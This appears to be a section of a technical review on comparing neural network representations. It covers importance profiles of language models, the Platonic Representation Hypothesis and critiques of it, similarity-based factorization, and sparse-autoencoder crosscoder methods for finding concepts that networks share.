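Jalouzot and colleagues also placed the profiles of all layers from all models on one map and connected each model's layers in order. Models from the same family trace very similar paths. In many families the path is a loop, with the last layers returning close to the first ones. Jalouzot and colleagues suggest that the loops may come from the training objective, since a language model has to turn its internal representations back into tokens at the end. Some models use the same table of vectors to read and predict tokens, which would encourage loops, but loops also appear in models with separate tables.

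A simpler possible explanation for the loop is that the MLEMs fit the early and late layers poorly. They reach a correlation of only about 0.2 there, so all importances must be small, and the profiles at both ends lie near zero and close to each other, whichever features matter most. A path that starts near zero, moves away in the well-fitted middle layers and returns as the fit declines will look like a loop even if the first and last layers have nothing in common.

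The RSA baseline gives some support to this explanation. Jalouzot and colleagues correlated the neural distances directly for all layers of the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. Models from the same family again followed similar paths, but the loops were no longer clear, even in GPT-2, which uses a single table for input and output. If the last layers returned to the organisation of the first, their distances should have become similar again. One could test the explanation by dividing each profile by its length before comparing, so that only the relative importance of the features counts. However, this would amplify the noise in importances from poorly fitted layers.

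The baseline includes only 14 of the 43 models, all of them Transformers from 2023 or earlier. It shows that models from the same family resemble each other even without named features, but not whether release date and architecture would affect raw distances in the same way as importance profiles.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The study bears on a larger dispute about whether neural networks become more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this comparison, images and texts are the shadows, and the networks infer the same world from both.

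"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will serve them all. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow, which further narrows the range of representations they are likely to learn.

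Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised case in which convergence is certain. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, the inner product of two representations in such a network becomes

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where P(x_a, x_b) is the probability of the two observations occurring close together and c is a constant. If every event in the world has exactly one image and one description, these probabilities are the same for images and texts. Both networks then have the same inner products and therefore the same distances. Real captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that the argument strictly holds only without such losses.

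To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues find each input's ten nearest neighbours in two networks and calculate the share that the networks have in common. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones shared more neighbours. Language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbours with vision models when given captions of the images the vision models processed. The share between language and vision models reached only 0.16, where 1 is perfect and unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a lot.

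Later studies disagree about what converges. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* showed that CKA gives wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated, and that reporting the best-matching pair of layers favours deeper networks. To correct for this, it compared each score with scores for randomly re-paired inputs. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language performance from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. On this evidence, networks converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall geometry.

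Even the agreement about neighbours may be rough. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they searched among 15 million inputs instead of 1,024. Among 1,024 inputs, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. They also found that the increase in overlap with better language models levels off for recent ones, although networks trained on the same type of input still agreed well.

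*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond neighbourhoods by linking all inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length. Larger models shared more of these links, but the trend flattened as the links were required to have more similar lengths.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these results conflict mainly because the studies apply criteria of different strength. Networks with identical distances must also meet every weaker criterion, but two networks can share all their neighbours and still differ in their distances. They also found that about 88 percent of the shared tree links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add less than they seem to. They traced the loss of the trend in CKA at least partly to the correction itself. When they fixed the layers in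 advance instead of searching for the best match, the trend with language-model size kept its direction. They therefore consider it open whether the whole geometry converges.

The MLEMs in the 43-model study use only the order of the neural distances, so two layers that rank all sentence pairs by distance in the same order will have the same importance profile, apart from small variations in fitting. But layers with the same profile can still have different geometries, as in the earlier example of two features whose shifts are perpendicular in one layer and aligned in another. The geometries can also differ in ways the 12 features don't predict. Similar profiles are therefore weak evidence that two models share a geometry, but clearly different profiles show that the models order the distances differently.

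Jalouzot and colleagues interpret their results as partial convergence. Transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks can have similar profiles, as the hypothesis predicts. But the models still group by family and generation, so size alone does not make them all converge. The study doesn't test the claim about images and text, since it uses only language models and sentences.

The low importance of parameter count in the second MLEM is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem, because this MLEM predicts distances from differences in size. Suppose two models with 100 million parameters are 0.5 apart and two with 10 billion are only 0.1 apart. The hypothesis predicts this, but the difference in size is zero for both pairs, so the MLEM has to treat them alike.

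The result for release date has the same ambiguity. If models from 2019 and 2025 have different profiles, profiles may be converging, or they may be changing without the models of any one year becoming more alike. A direct test would check whether the largest models from each of the ten families are closer to one another than the ten smallest are. Repeating the comparison with the five older and the five newer families would show whether profiles have converged over time.

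## Recovering interpretable dimensions from the similarities themselves

An importance profile can only contain features that a researcher thought to list. The 12 features in the comparison of 43 language models left much of the geometry unexplained, and the profiles don't show what the rest consists of. Another approach is to start without a list, look for a small number of properties that could have produced the similarities, and then interpret them.

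Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe a general method of this kind in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*. Similarity-based representation factorization (SRF) takes a matrix S of similarities between n items and approximates it by

$$S \approx WW^{\mathsf T},$$

where W has one row per item, one column per dimension and no negative entries. Each entry is a loading, the strength of a dimension in an item. The similarity of two items is the sum, over all dimensions, of the products of their loadings.

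Take three items and two dimensions:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Canary | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Lemon | 0 | 1 |

The dog and the canary have a similarity of 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The canary and the lemon have a similarity of 0.6, the dog and the lemon have a similarity of 0, and each item has a similarity of 1 with itself. The algorithm outputs only the numbers, and a person might then name the dimensions "animal" and "yellow".

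Each dimension represents something that items share. A contrast such as tense would therefore need two dimensions, one for past and one for present, because two sentences in the same tense resemble each other, whichever tense it is.

### Why the loadings cannot be negative

If W could have negative entries, many other tables would give the same similarities. In one of them, the loadings are (0.71, 0.71) for the dog, (0.99, 0.14) for the canary and (0.71, −0.71) for the lemon. The dog and the lemon now have equal loadings on the first dimension, and their similarity is zero only because the second dimension cancels the contribution of the first. The first dimension is hard to name, because it would have to be a property that dogs and lemons share equally but that makes them no more alike.

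If loadings can't be negative, their products can't cancel, so two items with a similarity of zero can't share any dimension. In this example, that leaves only one two-dimensional solution, apart from the order of the columns. The problem of multiple solutions also arose earlier, when the sum and difference of the tense and noun codes predicted the distances as well as the codes themselves did.

The constraint helps less when every item shares something with every other. If the dog and the lemon had a similarity of 0.3, the lemon could have a loading of 0.3 on the dog's dimension, or the dog could have a loading of 0.3 on the lemon's. We could not tell which from the similarities alone.

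SRF also needs similarities that are never negative. For network activations with both signs, Mahner and colleagues convert the distance d between two representations into

$$s = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

with σ set to 0.4 times the median distance. Two items at half the median distance then have a similarity of 0.46, and two at the median distance only 0.04. A pair twice as far apart as the median is almost indistinguishable from a pair at the median. SRF therefore mainly explains which items are close together, whereas an MLEM fitted to ranks gives the order of the large distances as much weight as the order of the small ones.

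### Choosing the number of dimensions

SRF merges separate properties if it has too few dimensions, and splits properties or fits noise if it has too many. Mahner and colleagues warn that the extra dimensions can still look meaningful. They choose the number of dimensions by hiding some of the similarities, fitting W to the others and checking how well WWᵀ predicts the hidden ones. They do this 25 times for each candidate number and keep the number with the smallest average error.

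Similarities depend on one another, which complicates the test. Suppose there is only one dimension, and item A has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with B and 0.8 with C. The similarity of B and C must then be 0.4. Hiding that value tests nothing, because the visible entries already determine it. With more dimensions, the same thing happens once enough entries are visible, and the test may then favour too many dimensions. SRF therefore leaves out part of the matrix before cross-validation, so that the training entries are too sparse to determine the hidden ones.

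This probably does not fully succeed. For one set of 1,854 images, each fit with 40 dimensions estimated 74,160 loadings from about 71 percent of the pairs, or 1.2 million similarities. A theorem in the same paper implies that about 73,000 similarities can be enough to determine the rest if the matrix contains no noise. Real similarities are noisy and never fit a small number of dimensions exactly, so the hidden entries still provide some test, but simulations are better evidence that the procedure works.

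### Simulations and the comparison with RSA

Mahner and colleagues tested SRF on similarity matrices generated from known dimensions. SRF recovered the dimensions accurately when each item had only a few of them, and less accurately as the dimensions became more diffuse and overlapping. Moderate noise reduced accuracy only slightly. When similarities were missing, SRF did better than methods that first filled the gaps with estimates. It also estimated the number of dimensions more accurately than the scree test and parallel analysis, two common methods in cognitive science. But all these matrices had the form that SRF assumes, so the simulations don't show how well it works when properties combine in other ways.

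Other simulations compared SRF and RSA as ways to test hypotheses. In RSA, other properties can hide the effect of the one being tested, as tense hid the noun in the earlier example. SRF first splits the similarity matrix into dimensions, and the researcher then tests the hypothesis against the dimension that matches it best. With four unrelated categorical properties, SRF detected the true properties at considerably higher noise levels than RSA did. Its advantage was even larger with correlated dimensions taken from human judgments, especially dimensions that had little influence on the overall similarities, such as softness.

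The comparison favoured SRF because SRF received the correct number of dimensions, which a researcher would not normally know, and because RSA tested each hypothesis on its own. MLEMs and regression on several matrices also separate the contributions of different properties, but the simulations included neither. The simulations show that separating the properties makes a test more sensitive, but not that one has to discover the properties to separate them.

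### From 2 dimensions to 268

Mahner and colleagues then applied SRF to eight sets of real data:

| Data | Items | Dimensions | R² | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments of faces, bodies and objects | 92 | 2 | 0.67 | >0.99 |
| Human ratings of animal pictures | 120 | 10 | 0.90 | >0.99 |
| Human ratings of varied pictures | 120 | 6 | 0.86 | >0.99 |
| Human odd-one-out choices | 1,854 | 35 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
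| CLIP, a vision-language network | 1,854 | 40 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex | 1,854 | 78 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Human brain scans of one person | 9,841 | 78 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Human word associations | 8,647 | 268 | – | 0.94 |

The median R² is 0.88 across the seven sets with similarities for nearly every pair. In the word associations, only 1.27 percent of pairs had a positive link, so the researchers instead checked whether SRF gave linked pairs higher similarities than unlinked ones, which it did in 95 percent of comparisons. Reliability measures how well the dimensions agree when the algorithm starts from different random loadings. High reliability means that the algorithm finds the same dimensions again in the same data, but it doesn't show that the algorithm would find them in new data.

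CLIP is the only artificial network in the table. Its 40 dimensions included perceptual ones, such as colour, and semantic ones, such as whether something is animate.

The similarities from the odd-one-out choices are noisy, which makes their low R² less worrying. SRF predicted 64.0 percent of held-out choices, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing and 67.7 percent agreement between people. An older model fitted directly to the choices predicted 64.1 percent, but used 66 dimensions instead of 35. The number of dimensions therefore depends on the method as well as on the people or network under study.

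### Comparing people with a vision network

The most detailed comparison of discovered dimensions is between people and VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) derived both sets of dimensions from the same task, picking the odd one out of three pictures. The human data were 4.7 million choices about 1,854 images of different objects.

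For VGG-16, they simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices among triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same objects. For each triplet, they computed the inner product between every pair of representations from the layer before the output. The pair with the largest inner product counted as the most similar, and the remaining photograph was the odd one out. Among the dog, the canary and the lemon, it would be the lemon.

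They then fitted non-negative loadings to each set of choices, using an older algorithm than SRF. The algorithm started with 150 dimensions, pushed most loadings towards zero and removed dimensions that applied to fewer than five objects. This left 68 dimensions for people, which accounted for 83 percent of the variation in the similarities, and 70 for VGG-16, which accounted for 84 percent.

Twelve people suggested labels for each of the network's dimensions after looking at 30 images with high or fairly high loadings. The labels for the human dimensions came from an earlier study. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, also classified every dimension as semantic, visual, mixed or unclear. They agreed 82 percent of the time, and a third rater settled the rest.

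Most of the human dimensions were semantic, such as "food-related". VGG-16 also had some semantic dimensions, but more of its dimensions were visual (such as "round" or "green") or mixed. The same was true of four other networks, although the difference was smaller for CLIP. In the study's preprint, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) report that the visual bias of VGG-16 was strongest in its early layers. They also checked the experts' classification by predicting the dimensions from text-trained word vectors for the objects' names. These vectors should predict semantic dimensions better than visual ones, and for the human dimensions this difference separated the two kinds with up to 90 percent accuracy.

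The dimensions help to explain the RSA score of 0.55 between people and VGG-16. The best-matching pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80 across images, and the other matches became gradually worse. Forty of the network's dimensions were needed to reach 95 percent of the agreement with the human similarities, so a few good matches can't explain that agreement. Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which had the most influence on each choice. In many triplets, people and VGG-16 had the same odd one out, but a semantic dimension had the most influence on the human choice and a visual one on the network's.

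### Dimensions that many networks share

Comparing networks with each other requires matching their dimensions. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this for 162 vision networks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They used the same kind of non-negative factorization as SRF to get 50 dimensions per network from 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 objects. For each pair of networks, they matched the dimensions one to one so that the loadings agreed as closely as possible. A dimension's "universality" is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 networks, corrected for chance.

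The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single network typically scored only 0.84 against each other, so the most widely shared dimensions reached nearly two thirds of what was possible.

Online participants looked at the 64 images with the highest loadings for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no common property among the images for 78 percent of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4 percent of the most shared ones. Of the most shared dimensions, 80 percent were at least partly semantic. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) also found dimensions that recur across networks with very different designs, and these covered both simple image statistics and semantic properties.

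A network's average universality had almost no correlation with its number of parameters (0.08) or its image classification accuracy (−0.04). Among 64 networks trained on the same task and data, architecture type made no significant difference to universality either. These results don't support the idea that networks converge as they grow, but they cover only vision networks and one layer of each.

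The dimensions that people can name therefore explain much of what these networks have in common, but less of each network on its own. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reconstructed the network's similarities. This loss had a correlation of only 0.01 with universality, so the dimensions peculiar to one network, most of which nobody could interpret, mattered as much to its similarities as the shared ones did. SRF finds these network-specific dimensions, which an MLEM with a list of familiar features would miss, but it doesn't show what they represent.

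Some representations may be hard to interpret because the method adds up non-negative dimensions, which can't recover concepts that a network represents at several levels of abstraction or stores in overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders aim to separate concepts stored in overlapping directions.

### Testing the names

Reconstructing the similarity matrix well is not evidence that the dimensions are named correctly, because WWᵀ is the same whether a column of W is called "animal", "furry" or "photographed outdoors". People usually name a dimension by looking at the images with the highest loadings on it, and in ordinary photographs these images tend to share several properties.

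Mahner and colleagues tested the names of VGG-16's dimensions by predicting the loadings of new or altered images from the network's activations. They did this in three ways:

- Heat maps showed which parts of an image had the most influence on a dimension.
- An image generator produced pictures with the highest possible loading on a dimension, which they compared with its label.
- Edits changed one property at a time, for example by turning a white toilet black or making bottles more curved, to see which loadings rose or fell.

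The results largely supported the names. The edits are the strongest of the three kinds of evidence because they separate properties that usually occur together, but the study gives only a few examples.

The dimensions' names looked less reliable when the researchers searched for images whose loadings differed between people and the network. Both had a dimension that seemed to mean "animal", and many images had high loadings on both. But some animals had very low loadings on the network's dimension, while cages, mesh and some natural objects had high ones. In VGG-16, a dimension for string-like things also included objects that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved. Heat maps of typical images and generated pictures could easily miss such exceptions because they only show where a dimension is strong.

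Some checks don't rely on people's impressions of the images. With 12 photographs of each object, Mahner and colleagues could measure whether a dimension depends on the kind of object or on the particular photograph. In the most shared tenth of the dimensions, about 78 percent of the variation in loadings was between kinds of object. In the least shared tenth, about 71 percent was between photographs of the same kind. This supports the distinction between semantic and visual dimensions, but neither this check nor the word-vector check can be used to determine whether a dimension represents "animal" or "furry".

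A different test used all 268 dimensions of the word associations together in a regression to predict people's ratings of other properties of the words. The correlations ranged from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for how positive or negative a word is, so the dimensions evidently contain information about meaning. But this test doesn't show whether the dimensions are named correctly, because the regression doesn't use their names.

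Agreement among raters isn't enough either. In the study of 162 networks, the typical rater chose the majority's label for 67 percent of the dimensions, even though there were only four labels to choose from. Even if all the raters agreed, a surplus dimension that fits noise could still have a convincing name.

A stricter test would check whether the name predicts the loadings of new images. People or a language model would rate the images on "animal" without seeing the loadings, and the researcher would compare the ratings with the loadings across the whole range, including near zero. The cages and the missing animals would then count as evidence against the name. If the name passed, "animal" could be added to the features in an MLEM, which would show how much it adds to features such as "furry" or "outdoors" in images where these vary separately.

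## Finding concepts that two networks share

Factorizing each network's similarities separately produces dimensions that must be matched afterward and may not correspond one to one. For example, one network might have a single dimension for "dog" while another has separate dimensions for fur and snouts. Newer methods learn concepts for several networks together, so that each concept has a counterpart in every network.

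### One code for several networks

Most of these methods build on the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns a representation x into a code z, a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero. Its decoder then adds up learned directions d_k in the proportions given by the code:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = \sum_k z_k\, d_k.$$

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make x̂ as close as possible to x across many stimuli. Each position in the code, called a slot, ideally stands for one concept. People name these concepts the same way they name SRF's dimensions.

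An SAE usually has more slots than the layer has units. For example, an SAE for a layer with two units might have three slots: "dog" with the direction (1, 0), "grass" with (0, 1) and "ball" with (0.6, 0.8). If only one slot may be active at a time, the representation (1.2, 1.6) has the code (0, 0, 2), which means a ball. In this way, a layer can store more concepts than it has units, as long as few of them occur together.

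If the reconstruction is exact, the codes and directions also determine the neural distances. The squared distance between stimuli i and j is

$$\sum_{k,l} (z_{ik}-z_{jk})(z_{il}-z_{jl})\; d_k\cdot d_l,$$

which is the MLEM formula with signed differences in learned concepts instead of differences in named features. Two networks can therefore have identical codes and still disagree about distances. If the direction for "dog" has a length of 3 in one network and 0.3 in the other, both have the concept, but it adds 100 times as much to the squared distances in the first.

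Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they described as a preliminary research note. A crosscoder has one encoder per network and adds the encoders' outputs for the same stimulus to get a common code. Each network's decoder then reconstructs that network's representation from the code. Each slot in the code therefore has one direction per network. If a slot's direction in network B has almost no length, its concept seems to belong to network A alone.

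Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, do without the sum. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick one network at random and encode its representations of a batch of images.
2. Use this code to reconstruct every network's representations of the same images.
3. Add up the errors, and update the encoder and decoder of the network picked in step 1.

After training, a representation from one network is enough to reconstruct another network's representation of the same image.

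Thasarathan and colleagues trained a Universal SAE with 6,144 slots on the last layers of three vision networks released between 2020 and 2023. ViT was trained to classify labelled photographs, SigLIP to match images with captions, and DINOv2 to give consistent representations to different views of an image. More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three networks, including "yellow" and open animal jaws. A few were active almost only in DINOv2, including converging perspective lines and the corners of box-like objects.

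A concept can be active equally often in different networks but for different images. When a concept was active in DINOv2, it was also active in both ViT and SigLIP 27 percent of the time on average. The corresponding figures for concepts active in ViT and SigLIP were 33 and 34 percent. Concepts that contributed more to the reconstruction tended to be active in all three networks at once more often, with a correlation of 0.63. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a concept that is active more often has more chances to be active in all three networks at once and also contributes more on average.

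Only 23 to 38 percent of the universal concepts had a counterpart in an SAE trained on one of the networks alone, even with a lenient threshold of 0.5 cosine similarity between directions. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training misses, but joint training could also have created some of them. A useful comparison would be two SAEs trained separately on the same network, since those need not agree either.

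### Translation and concept consistency

Crosscoders and Universal SAEs both aim at shared concepts, but they train for different things. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish two claims that earlier work had often run together. Translation means that A's code is enough to rebuild B's representation of the same stimulus. Concept consistency means that both networks give the stimulus the same code, so that their concepts match one to one. Each claim has its own loss, averaged over stimuli:

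$$\mathcal L_{\text{translation}} = \big\lVert \mathrm{dec}_B(\mathrm{enc}_A(x_A)) - x_B \big\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{consistency}} = \big\lVert \mathrm{enc}_A(x_A) - \mathrm{enc}_B(x_B) \big\rVert^2$$

Here x_A and x_B are the two networks' representations of one stimulus. Training can add either loss, or both, to the usual reconstruction error.

In theory, consistency and translation are equivalent if each SAE reconstructs its own network's representations perfectly and the decoders are injective, meaning that different codes always produce different representations. Consistency implies translation with perfect reconstruction alone, because A's code is the same as B's code, which B's decoder turns into x_B. The other direction also requires injectivity. Under translation, B's decoder produces x_B from both A's code and B's code, so the two codes must be the same.

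But an SAE with more slots than units cannot have an injective decoder, so different codes can produce the same activations. In the two-unit layer, the codes (0, 0, 2) and (1.2, 1.6, 0) both produce (1.2, 1.6), so one network's code for a ball could correspond to the other's code for a dog on grass even though translation is perfect. Limiting the number of active slots helps, since a limit of one rules out the second code, which uses two.

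Sparsity doesn't fully solve the problem. Dhimoila and colleagues describe how training can get stuck. Suppose that early in training, "dog" ends up in slot 7 for network A and in slot 12 for network B. The easiest way to reduce the translation loss is for B's decoder to learn a dog direction in slot 7 and A's decoder to learn one in slot 12. Every dog then translates perfectly both ways, but the two networks' codes for the same dog have no active slot in common.

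### Tests of the two properties

To measure the properties separately, Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark called InterVenchA, which takes something learned from one network's concepts and tries it on another network. For example, a probe for golden retrievers in network A is a weighted combination of a few slots. The consistency test applies the same weights to the same slots of B's code, without retraining. The translation test uses the weights to combine B's directions for those slots into a probe, then applies it to B's representations. Other tests delete slots chosen in one network and check whether the same information disappears from the other.

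They ran the benchmark on a ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with these average scores (0 means that nothing transfers, and about 1 that everything does):

| Training | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation loss | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Consistency loss | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both losses | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Universal SAE | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Coupled SAE, 1% of images paired | 0.73 | 0.79 |

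Each loss improved its own property and did little for the other. The low translation score in the third row is surprising because that direction of the proof doesn't need injective decoders, though it does need perfect reconstruction and identical codes, which real SAEs don't achieve. It is also odd that, in the same row, probes built on a network's own concepts scored zero in that network but 0.46 after transfer to another, since a probe should normally work best on the network it comes from. The results for two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, follow the same pattern but are less extreme. Training for translation gave a translation score of 0.66 and a consistency score of 0.31, while training for consistency gave 0.23 and 0.67.

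The Coupled SAE in the last row uses an existing architecture, with a separate encoder and decoder for each network. It combines both losses with two others that don't need paired stimuli.

To test whether the benchmark matches human judgment, Dhimoila and colleagues showed eight volunteers the images that most strongly activated a slot in one network. The volunteers then chose the more similar of two sets of images from another network, one from the same slot and one from a random slot. Over 2,063 trials, they picked the same slot 66.5 percent of the time for concepts that were well matched according to the benchmark, 58.6 percent for badly matched concepts, and 51.7 percent for SAEs trained separately. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between concepts, the odds of picking the same slot were 1.50 times as high for well-matched concepts as for badly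 matched ones, and 2.75 times as high as for the separate SAEs.

The benchmark therefore measures something people can see. But guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, so people often failed to see the correspondence even for the concepts with the best scores. The volunteers were colleagues and relatives of the researchers, but they did not know the study's purpose.

### Training with few matched pairs

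Both losses need pairs of representations, one from each network, of the same stimulus. Pairs are easy to get for two vision networks, since one can show both the same photographs, but good pairs of images and texts are scarcer. Without pairs, one can still require A's translated representations to have the same overall distribution as B's representations, or each slot to have the same distribution of values in both networks.

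Two networks' distributions can match even when a shared slot represents a different concept in each. Suppose a tenth of the images show dogs, another tenth show cars, and each of these images gives the slot for its concept a value of 1. If network A uses a slot for dogs and network B uses the same slot for cars, that slot's values have the same distribution in both networks.

In one of Dhimoila and colleagues' synthetic datasets, matching distributions worked as well as using pairs, but on real vision networks it failed for individual images. With both distribution losses and no pairs, the consistency score was zero, and the translated representations explained none of the variation in the other network's actual representations. Matching only the distribution of the representations let some probes transfer, with a translation score of 0.52, but it reconstructed individual images no better.

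Pairing a small share of the images was enough to fix this. Dhimoila and colleagues applied the distribution losses to all 1.2 million training images and the two paired losses to only 1 percent of them, about 12,000. This gave the scores of 0.73 and 0.79 in the table. Pairs alone also gave high scores, but with so few of them, training matched full pairing only when combined with distribution matching. With 0.1 percent of images paired, the scores fell to 0.60 and 0.54, though the same share was enough for the two language models.

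The consistency score of 0.79 is higher than the 0.62 for training with every image paired. However, the fully paired run in the table did not use distribution matching, so this doesn't mean that fewer pairs are better.

### Looking for one vision network's concepts in another

A common code isn't the only way to match concepts. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, extract concepts from one network and then look for them in the other. Their method, RSVC, handles one class of images at a time:

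1. Collect the images that either network assigns to the class, cut them into patches, and record both networks' activations.
2. Factorize the first network's activations into ten concepts, which gives every patch a non-negative strength for each concept.
3. Predict these strengths from the second network's activations, using a linear regression that favours a small number of units.
4. Correlate the predicted strengths with the actual ones.

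This is decoding with a discovered concept as the target, so a high correlation doesn't show that the concept affects the second network's distances.

To find out whether a poor match affects the first network's behaviour, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a concept's actual strengths with the predicted ones, rebuilt the activations, and classified the images again with the network's final layer. The worse the match, the more the classifications changed. But replacing concepts that had little influence on the network's decisions had almost no effect on its outputs, even when the match was poor.

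The researchers also tested RSVC on a difference they had created. They trained two small networks on photographs of birds, some with a pink square added. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70 percent of the photographs of one species, the common eider, so it helped to identify that species. In the second's, it appeared on half of all photographs and was useless for identification. RSVC found a concept for the square in the first network, with a similarity of about zero to anything in the second. Other concepts still matched well between the networks.

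In four pairs of ordinary vision networks, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. Differences in behaviour came mostly from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, but some important concepts had no good match. One concept in a ResNet-50 represented hands lifting a barbell. When this concept's strength was predicted from a small ViT, the predictions were too high for images of weight plates and too low for images of people near gym equipment. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that the ViT has no feature for hands lifting weights. However, they tested a linear prediction from a single layer, so the ViT could still represent this nonlinearly or in another layer.

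### Starting from the pairs on which distances disagree

A second method by Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, from *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), starts from the neural distances themselves. RDX, as they call it, ranks all other images by their distance from image i, separately in each network. If image j has rank r_A in network A and r_B in network B, the disagreement about the pair is

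$$G = \tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{r_A - r_B}{\min(r_A, r_B)}\right),$$

where γ controls how quickly the value levels off. Dividing by the smaller rank gives priority to close neighbours. For an image that is the nearest neighbour in A and has rank 101 in B, the fraction is −100. For ranks of 500 and 600 it is only −0.2, although the difference in rank is the same. RDX then clusters the images so that pairs with strongly negative values end up together. The result is small sets of 9 to 25 images that A places close together and B does not.

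Ordinary factorization can miss such differences. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two training stages of a network that recognises the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8, one with 94 percent accuracy and a later one with 98 percent. When they factorized each stage separately, the example images were nearly the same for both, because the stages differed on ambiguous digits and people usually look at a concept's strongest examples. RDX found particular styles of 3, 5 and 8 that the earlier stage confused.

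RDX also recovered differences that the researchers had built in. In one test, they represented each bird photograph by a network's scores for 112 named properties, then deleted the score for spotted wings and compared the shortened list with the full one. RDX found sets of images that were grouped together only under the shortened list, and one of these sets mixed birds with spotted and plain wings. This comes close to explaining the difference with a named feature, although a person still has to look at the images and supply the name.

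In a comparison of real networks, RDX showed that DINOv2 separates tan gibbons from gibbons with white fur on the chin, while the older DINO mixes them. To score the explanations, Kondapaneni and colleagues counted how often two images in a set were closer in A than in B. RDX did better than every factorization method they tried, which is expected because it chooses images by nearly the same criterion. The results on built-in differences are stronger evidence. The link to behaviour is also weaker than in RSVC, because only some of the differences found in a comparison of maple species matched differences in classification. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) has since reused the calculation as a training signal for a network that learns from another.

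### Concepts that the training objective creates

RDX needs no training, but SAE-based methods do, and their training objective can affect which concepts appear to be shared. For example, if a crosscoder's encoder for A gives "dog" a value of 3 and its encoder for B gives it 0, the common code still contains a 3, so "dog" looks like a concept that both networks have. Dhimoila and colleagues found that a crosscoder scored 0.79 for consistency with its common code, but zero when each encoder had to produce a code alone. The translation score fell from 0.60 to 0.32.

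Training can also make shared concepts look specific to one network. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines crosscoders that compare a base model with the chat model made from it. The original training loss penalises each active slot by its value times the summed lengths of its two directions. The paper describes two problems with this penalty.

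The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, its slot has a value of 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.2. The loss for a base direction of length b is (0.1 − b)² + 0.2b, which is smallest at b = 0. By the same calculation, the chat direction shrinks only from 1 to 0.9. The concept then appears to exist only in the chat model.

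The second is latent decoupling, in which two private slots represent one shared concept. A shared slot with a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two private slots, each with a direction of length 1 in one model, have the same total penalty, so the loss does not discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind in which the base-only and chat-only directions were the same.

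They propose two remedies:

- Latent scaling tests a supposedly private slot after training. It finds the multiple of the slot's chat direction that best explains the base model's representations, and divides it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is private, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally.
- BatchTopK changes the training. It drops the penalty on length and keeps a fixed number of active slots per batch, so splitting a concept uses up two places instead of one.

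On Gemma 2 2B, the original loss produced 3,176 chat-only slots, most of which failed the latent scaling test. Most of the chat-only slots from BatchTopK passed. Many of these represented a clear concept, such as false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings.

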